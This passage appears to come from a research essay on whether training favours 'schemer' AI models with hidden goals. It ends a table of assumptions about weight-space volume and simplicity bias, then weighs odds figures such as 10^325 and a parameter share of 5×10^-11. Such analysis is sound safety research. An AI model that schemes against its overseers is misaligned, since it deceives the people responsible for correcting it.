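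| Volume matters only between basins | Can favour the schemer if the models are in different basins; no prediction if they share one |
| The path through weight space decides which region it reaches | No reliable effect |
| It favours simple goals because they free parameters for other uses | Negligible, because the saving is one parameter in 20 billion |

The small share makes the difference negligible only under the last assumption. The evidence from small networks doesn't support the first assumption in its literal form, so 10^325 is not a realistic estimate of the odds of getting a schemer. But the calculation does show that a share of 5×10^-11 can't by itself rule out a decisive effect.
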